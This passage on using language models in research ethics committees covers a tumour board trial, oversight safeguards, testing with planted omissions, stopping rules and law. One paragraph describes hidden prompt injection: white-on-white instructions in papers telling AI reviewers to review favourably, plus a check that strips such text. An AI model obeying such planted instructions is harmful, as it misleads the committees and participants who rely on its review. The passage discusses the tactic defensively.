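If a comment is labelled as AI-written, a committee member who dislikes AI may reject a valid point about safety monitoring that she would have accepted from a colleague. Researchers could test this by mixing the model's comments with members' own and having the committee assess them all before learning who wrote each one. Meincke and colleagues suggest something similar for organisations, though they recognise that concealing the source, even temporarily, raises questions about manipulation.

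### A real committee, but for cancer treatment

The trial closest to an ethics committee's work took place in a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who recommend treatment for people with cancer. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied the regular board at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany, whose members included surgeons, cancer doctors, radiologists and pathologists. Like an ethics committee, they had to combine different kinds of expertise and agree on a recommendation from an imperfect file.

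The researchers gave the files of 17 patients to two small models, Gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, which ran on an ordinary laptop so that no data left the hospital. The board discussed each patient as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed. Members saw the models' suggestions only after reaching a recommendation. They could then change it only if the suggestions revealed something they had overlooked or misjudged. The ethics committee that approved the study had insisted on this arrangement.

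The board changed one of its 17 recommendations. Gemma pointed out that a scan had shown a second abnormality that nobody had followed up, and the board added a note that the patient needed a further examination. Supporters of dividing the work expect this sort of contribution from a model, since the information was in the file and busy people had missed it. But this was a single case, and the study had no control group that took a second look without a model.

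The models were much less convincing when they recommended treatment. Gemma's first choice fully matched the board's for six patients, and gpt-oss's did for seven. The models sometimes confused taking a tissue sample with removing a tumour, and gpt-oss repeatedly required an expensive scan before recommending anything. In 30% of their ratings, members thought the output of Gemma, the model that caught the missed finding, could improve the board's recommendation, but in 27% they considered it potentially hazardous. The figures for gpt-oss were 23% and 17%.

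Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even with these two, the order of work limited the harm, because the board had already settled on a treatment before it read a bad suggestion. That order may also have hidden some of the benefit, since specialists who have just agreed on a plan and still have other patients to discuss may not be eager to reopen it. Length was another obstacle. The researchers had asked for no more than 100 words, but Gemma's typical answer was 256, while the board's own recommendations were typically 20.

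With one change in 17 cases, the true rate of changes could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. Buhr and colleagues calculate that a trial would need about 240 patients to show reliably that a model improves the board's recommendations. If an ethics trial needed as many cases, an English research ethics committee that reviews six studies a month would take more than three years to supply them. The median ethics service in a large American hospital, with 32 consultations a year, would take seven and a half years. A convincing trial would therefore have to recruit many committees at once, and the committees would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an improvement.

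## Oversight arrangements for a committee that uses a model

Until there is a trial of that size, a committee that uses a model has to plan for the model being wrong and its members failing to notice. Most of the safeguards are ordinary office procedures, such as writing down an opinion before a meeting or making a named person responsible for a check. Hardly anyone has tested them in a working ethics committee.

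### One application, from submission to appeal

In a hypothetical example, a kidney specialist wants to test a drug for severe itching in 120 people on dialysis. The nurses who connect these patients to the machine three times a week would ask them to take part. Participants would stay two more hours after some sessions for a blood test. The hospital's research ethics committee uses a model to check for omissions.

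| Step | What could go wrong | Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Confidential papers reach an outside company | Approved systems only | Possibly a weaker model | Official rule in the UK, no published test |
| Screening | The model's suggestion sends a risky study to light review | Staff choose the route | Staff time | Proposed only |
| First reading | Members stop looking once they have a list | Written views first | Reviewers' time | Tested in diagnosis, no clear benefit |
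| Meeting | Everyone assumes someone else checked the output | One named member checks it | That member's time | Proposed only |
| Decision letter | Nobody can tell later what the model did | Disclosure and a full record | Storage, more disputes | Proposed only |
| Appeal | The same model repeats its mistake | New people read the application unaided | A second review | Appeals to people exist, untested with models |

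Before accepting any applications, the committee should write down what the model may do. The model may list missing documents and contradictions, with page references, and search for similar past decisions. It may also draft a letter once the members have decided what the letter should say. It may never approve a study, refuse one or declare one exempt, and it may not return an application as incomplete unless a member of staff agrees. Repeatedly returning an application in effect refuses it, even though each return looks clerical. The model may suggest closer review than staff had planned, but not lighter review.

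Existing rules limit what one reviewer can do alone. Under the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022), the national policy on research ethics, a single board member may approve a minimal-risk study, but a refusal has to go to the full board. American rules on expedited review are similar. Both sets of rules protect researchers from one person's veto, and accept some risk of a mistaken approval because the studies are low-risk and the reviewer can be held accountable. A model can't be held accountable, so it should not be able to approve or refuse a study on its own. American regulators considered giving software more authority in 2015, when they proposed an online tool that would have determined whether a study was exempt, but they left it out of the revised rule.

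The specialist's application contains a drug company's unpublished data. The Health Research Authority (HRA) said in May 2024 that, under its policy for English committees, staff and members must not put applications, official letters, commercially sensitive information or meeting minutes into public AI systems such as ChatGPT. They may use only systems that the HRA manages or that a valid data-sharing agreement covers. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* also treats cloud-based models as inappropriate for confidential protocols. According to National Health Executive's *Leading research funders agree to not use AI during peer-review process*, leading British research funders went further for grant applications and ruled out any use of generative AI in peer review.

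A hospital can run a small model on its own servers, though small models tend to miss more. It can also pay for a larger one under a contract that forbids the provider from training on the committee's files and sets a date for deleting them. Neither arrangement protects the files if a member finds the approved system too slow and uses her own chatbot account at home instead.

At screening, the model flags that the protocol has no plan for drowsiness, a known side effect of the drug, and that the consent form mentions four blood tests while the protocol has six. Its list also includes a question about how the researchers will get children's agreement, although the study is for adults. A staff analyst confirms the first two points, deletes the third and sends the study to the full committee, but holds back the list for now.

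UK committees already have a form that would suit the next step. The HRA's *Ethics review form* is for lead reviewers to complete before the meeting, and other members may use it too. A committee could withhold the model's list until reviewers had submitted their forms. If each reviewer spent an extra 15 minutes writing about each of six studies, this would take 18 more hours a month in total for twelve members, or three for two lead reviewers. Doctors who answered before seeing a model's analysis did no better than those who saw the analysis first, so a committee should probably start by asking only the lead reviewers to do this.

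Some exceptions are justified. According to HRA minutes, one member of the HRA's community committee, which advised on the policy, did not want AI forbidden, especially if it helps people who find it difficult to read all the paperwork. An ethics committee member who has this difficulty could use software that reads the documents aloud or puts them into plainer language, as long as it doesn't list the ethical issues for them.

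One of the two lead reviewers notices the missing plan for drowsiness. The other, a community member who was once on dialysis herself, writes that the hospital minibus, which the file doesn't mention, leaves at four, so anyone who stays for the blood test will have to find another way home. Former research participants know this sort of thing, and the Government of Canada considers it highly desirable for boards to include them.

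At the meeting, the members discuss their own points before the chair shows them the model's list. One lead reviewer has already checked each item on the list against the application and signed that check. She has also looked in the application for a few safeguards that the model reported as present, in case it was wrong. The hospital should still be accountable for choosing the tool. Otherwise she will take the blame for omissions that nobody could reasonably have found.

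The model's status resembles that of an outside adviser. In Canada, an adviser whom a board consults about one study cannot vote and doesn't count towards the quorum, the number of members who must attend. The board may ignore the advice. But someone without a vote can still influence the board. The Government of Canada warns that a senior administrator may sway the decision just by sitting in on a meeting. A confidently written report from the model that arrives before every discussion could do the same.

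The committee gives a provisional opinion. It wants a plan for drowsiness, transport for people who stay late, and somebody other than the dialysis nurses to ask for consent, since patients may hesitate to refuse the people they depend on.

The committee's record should include the model's exact version, the date, its settings, the full instructions, the documents it received and everything it produced. It should also show which flags the members rejected and why. Keeping only the instructions would not be enough, because running them again may produce different answers even with the same version. Mitsuyama and colleagues used the setting that minimises random variation, but DeepSeek-R1 still gave the same yes-or-no answer three times in a row in only 85% of cases.

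The HRA form for recording members' first thoughts comes with an instruction to delete electronically saved copies after the final opinion. Members may write more frankly if they know their notes will be deleted. But if every copy is deleted, an auditor can't check whether members are noticing less on their own than they used to. A committee could keep anonymous copies for a fixed period.

The committee should tell researchers on the application form that a model will read their documents, and state in the decision letter what the model did and who made the decision. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend this kind of openness, though they recognise that people may see a committee's use of AI as an abdication of its duty. Some applicants will also blame the model for any decision they dislike. The committee can best answer them with reasons that make sense without mentioning the model. For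 example, it could write "the drug causes drowsiness and some participants drive home" rather than "the system flagged it".

The specialist agrees to the first two changes but not the third, because only the dialysis nurses have time to ask for consent. The committee is now inclined to refuse. A Canadian board in this position has to give the researcher all its reasons and a chance to reply before making a final decision. If it still refuses, he can appeal, but the institution can't simply overrule the board.

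The people who hear the appeal should read the application, the committee's reasons and the applicant's reply before they see anything from a model. If they began with the same model and file as the committee, they would probably start from the same list. By reading the documents first, they might find an answer that the committee had missed, such as having a research nurse from another ward speak to patients on their days off dialysis. A second review takes time, and a small hospital may have to ask another institution to do it.

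Researchers can appeal when a committee refuses a study, but participants rarely learn that a committee should have refused one. If the study drug makes a patient drowsy and she falls on the way home, she needs a way to reach somebody who can reopen the decision to approve the study. The consent form should therefore give a contact who is independent of the research team, and the committee should be able to suspend its approval, as Canadian boards can.

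### Patient files and urgent cases

A clinical ethics service can use much the same procedure, but it has less time and holds more intimate records. In *Ethicists Can Proactively Prepare for AI Systems*, Craig Klugman expects ethicists to use AI to summarise large patient charts, help with case intake and write notes. A chart summary needs as much checking as a list of issues. If it leaves out a nurse's remark that the patient seemed frightened of her son, the consultant may never ask about it.

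The American College of Physicians recommends that doctors tell patients when AI is involved in their care, according to Epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). This is harder than usual with Mrs Haddad, who does not yet know her diagnosis. A consultant could tell her, through the interpreter, that the team uses a computer program to check whether it has forgotten anything, and ask whether she minds. If she does mind, she should get the same consultation without it. The consultant should enter only the facts that the question requires. Removing her name helps, but her age (81), illness, family and date of admission may still make her easy to recognise.

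A doctor who needs advice at three in the morning cannot wait for two reviewers to write down their views. The hospital could let her use an approved model to list questions if she writes down her own plan first and an ethics consultant reviews the case the next day. If the patient or family objects to the advice, they should be able to ask for a different consultant. None of these arrangements has been tested in a trial, and the next-day review would be hard to staff in a hospital whose ethics service handles one case a year.

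### Testing a tool before anyone relies on it

It makes sense for a committee to test a model on its own past cases first. In 2024, the HRA planned a similar test, in which a tool would review past committee data and the HRA would compare its output with official standards and with what staff and members had found. The HRA later said in a blog post that it would use past applications with the applicants' approval and hoped to run a larger pilot in 2025. It does not seem to have published any results.

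Testing a model on past cases shows whether it finds the issues the committee found, but not whether it finds issues the committee missed. If the developers train the model on the committee's archive, they need to hold back some cases for the test, preferably the most recent ones.

Planting omissions avoids the first problem. Someone takes a sound application and deletes, say, the paragraph on who can stop the trial, or changes a dose in the consent form but not in the protocol. Two members grade in advance how much harm each change could do. Some applications should stay unchanged to show how many false alarms the model raises. A few should have awkward formats, since a member of the HRA's community committee asked how AI would assess an information sheet that relies on infographics.

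A perfect score on a small test is less reassuring than it looks. If a model misses a proportion *p* of all omissions, and its misses are independent, its chance of catching all *n* planted ones is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that misses one in ten omissions has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 out of 30. A perfect score on 30 omissions therefore rules out a miss rate much above 10%, but not one of 8%. To rule out a rate above 5%, a committee would need a perfect score on about 60. Preparing that many could take weeks, so committees would do well to share the work.

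Each application should go through the model several times. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* did this, but its standard was lenient because it rated reproducibility as high if at least eight runs in ten were fully or partly consistent with the source. A model that overlooked a dangerous drug interaction in two runs out of ten could still meet this standard, and if each application were run only once, one such study in five would go unflagged.

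Combining three runs would reduce the miss rate to less than 1% if the misses were random. But it wouldn't help with a type of problem that the model never detects, and members would have to read the false alarms from all three runs. Consistency isn't a sign of quality. In the study by Mitsuyama and colleagues, Llama-3-8B gave the same answer every time, but its answers differed most from the other models' answers.

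The committee also needs separate results for each language and community it serves. It could translate the same applications, with the same omissions, into Bengali. If the model found 27 of 30 omissions in English and 21 of 30 in Bengali, the gap would be 20 percentage points, but with so few omissions the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40. The committee would need a larger test before relying on either figure. People from each community should also judge the model's flags, because a model might find every missing document and still flag an ordinary family discussion as coercion.

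All these tests measure only the model. Before adopting it, the committee should also hold a few practice meetings with reports that contain deliberate mistakes, including a false statement that nothing is missing. If members accept most of the mistakes, a better model will not be enough.

### Testing it afterwards, and stopping

Airports test their X-ray operators by inserting fake images of weapons among the scans of real luggage. A committee could similarly add an invented application to its agenda every few months, with a problem that the model's report leaves out. Members would know about the tests but not when to expect them. Each test would take the place of a real study, which might have to wait a month. The HRA's exercises, in which many committees reviewed the same study, show that test applications are at least feasible.

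The committee should keep a fixed set of test applications and rerun them whenever the provider updates the model, and after any change to the instructions, the documents the model can search or the software that converts files. The committee should keep using the old version until the new one passes, and the contract has to allow this. The provider must not see the test set, because the provider could then improve the score without improving the model.

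It is best to agree on reasons to stop before anyone has a stake in defending the tool. No study supports particular thresholds, but a committee could begin with these:

- Confidential material reaches a system that the institution has not approved. All use stops at once.
- The model's output decides a study's route or outcome and no named person has checked it. All use stops until the committee knows how this happened.
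- The model misses a planted problem that could have killed or seriously injured someone. Staff stop using it for that type of study until it passes a new test.
- A sufficiently large test shows that it finds at least ten percentage points fewer problems in one language than in another. Staff stop using it for applications in the weaker language.
- The provider changes the model without notice. Staff stop using it until they have repeated the tests.
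- Members' written views contain a quarter fewer valid points than they did before the model arrived. The committee works without it for three months.
- After a year, it has added no important point that members accepted. The hospital cancels the contract.

The chair should be able to stop the model without asking the finance department. That is realistic only if the committee can still work without it, so perhaps one meeting in six should take place with no model. Studies reviewed at those meetings would lose whatever benefit the model brings, but newer members would get practice at finding problems, and the committee would have something to compare its other meetings with.

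### Applications written for the model

Once researchers know that a model screens their applications, some will write them to pass the screening. They can run a draft through a similar model, add a sentence wherever it flags a problem, and submit when it flags nothing more. The kidney specialist could add "Participants will be monitored for drowsiness" without having anyone to do the monitoring.

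In 2023 the HRA published quality standards for the information that researchers give participants, and compliance became compulsory that December. Committees raised an average of 5.4 points about these materials in a sample of 26 applications from October 2023, and 2.83 in a sample of 18 from February 2024. The samples were small and there was no comparison group, but researchers had probably learned from the published standards what to include. The figures don't show whether participants understood the information any better. HRA staff record only whether the required information is present, and the committee decides whether it is suitable for the people in the study. A committee that replaced the staff check with a model would still need to decide suitability itself.

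Universities already encourage researchers to use AI on their applications. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025) includes ready-made prompts. San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* permits AI-written answers but warns that errors in them may lead to extra rounds of revision. The Osler research ethics board, at a Canadian hospital, wants researchers to disclose AI-written text under its *Guideline on the Use and Disclosure of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Disclosure is useful, but it would not reveal whether the specialist has found someone to watch for drowsiness. A committee member can find out by asking him who will be on duty on a Saturday.

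Some applicants may also try to manipulate the model directly. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found research papers that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. An applicant could hide similar instructions in white text on a white background. Software can remove text that a human reader would not see, and staff should report it to the committee because it is relevant to whether the researcher can be trusted. This check takes little effort, but it won't catch every trick.

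Problems that both models miss are harder to deal with. If the researcher's model drafts an application with no insurance for injured participants, and the committee's model comes from the same company, the committee's model may also miss the omission. Using a different provider might help a little. It would probably help more if members read the application before the model's report.

### Who sells the tool

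A vendor has reasons to present its tool favourably, and it often knows more than the buyer about how the tool fails. It might also sell a drafting tool to drug companies and a checking tool to the committees that review their studies. Applications written with the drafting tool would probably do well with the checking tool, and the vendor could advertise this to both groups.

Commercial review boards have a related conflict, since they may use these tools and also help write the rules for them. Two of the people who wrote the 2025 call for guidelines on AI in ethics review work for Advarra. Their paper recommends strict limits, including that people make the final decisions, but a regulator drawing up rules should also hear from research participants and from people who have no product or service to sell.

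To protect itself, a committee should have a contract with the vendor that lets it publish its test results, including bad ones, and never ties payment to how many studies it approves or how quickly. Nobody who owns shares in the vendor or takes fees from it should choose the tool or judge its tests. These terms may deter some vendors or raise the price. American rules already bar board members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but those rules deal with conflicts over a study, so a member's shares in a software company would easily go unnoticed.

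### The law in late 2026

American law leaves the decision with people but barely regulates how they reach it. Section 46.107 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a review board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. FindLaw's *IRB functions and operations* (2025) reproduces the quorum rule as the Labor Department adopted it. Unless a study qualifies for expedited review, a majority of members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present must approve the study. A board may invite outside experts, but they may not vote, a rule already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

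Section 46.110 lets the chair, or experienced members the chair selects, carry out expedited review for the board. They can approve a study or require changes, but cannot refuse it. If the full board refuses a study, section 46.109 entitles the researcher to written reasons and a chance to respond.

These rules assume that members are people, so a model can't count toward the five members or the quorum. But a board could follow them all even if its members read only the model's report. eCFR's *IRB functions and operations* also requires boards to follow written procedures when they review studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. A board that gives part of its review to a model should presumably describe that part in its procedures.

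The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for medical research, also does not mention models when it describes ethics committees. Under the 2024 version, a committee must work transparently and be independent enough to resist undue influence from researchers, sponsors and others. It needs adequate resources, familiarity with local circumstances, and at least one member of the general public. A model might ease a shortage of resources, but it cannot serve as the member of the public. A committee that couldn't explain what its model did would hardly be working transparently.

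The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rule on human oversight, but it probably doesn't cover an ordinary tool for checking research applications. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but not research ethics review.

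A clinical tool is a less certain case. A program like METHAD that recommends treatment for a particular patient might count as a medical device, and a device that needs outside assessment under EU law can also be high-risk under the AI Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A committee could adopt the requirements of Article 14 voluntarily, since they describe fairly well what a mixed committee needs.

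### Official guidance on committees' own use of AI

Regulators have published much more about how committees should review AI research than about how committees should use AI themselves, and the titles are easy to confuse. *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* and *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, both from 2022, deal with studies that develop or use AI. Both are by SACHRP, an expert committee that advised the US health department, and they are advisory rather than official policy.

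American guidance on boards' own use of AI may be slow to arrive. JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* reports that the health department has dissolved SACHRP and that the federal office for research protections has lost staff, including its director. The successor committee's first project is on the administrative oversight of research instead. Northeastern University's office already uses AI every day to help draft feedback, according to its advice to researchers.

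In the UK, the HRA's 2024 restriction on public AI systems applies to committees' own use, though it is mainly about confidentiality. The HRA's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026) covers researchers' use of AI and training for members who review AI studies, but not members' use of AI to review studies.

Canada's chapter on how boards should work does not mention AI tools, and none of the twelve official answers in the Government of Canada's *REB Review* concerns them. The country's research agencies do have guidance on AI in the review of funding applications, but that review decides which studies deserve money, not whether they are safe to run. In Australia, Southern Cross University's *Guide for assessing research involving AI* covers AI in the studies under review, and the national research ethics authorities do not seem to have issued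 guidance on committees' own use of it.

The World Health Organization has gone furthest toward setting a standard, with a chapter on using AI for ethics review in its 2026 guidance. The guidance concerns research and does not bind committees. For advice on patients in the United States, the obvious body to set a standard is the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, which publishes the core competencies for ethics consultants. It does not appear to have issued a standard on consultants' own use of language models, so hospitals have to rely on privacy law, general guidance for doctors and their own rules.
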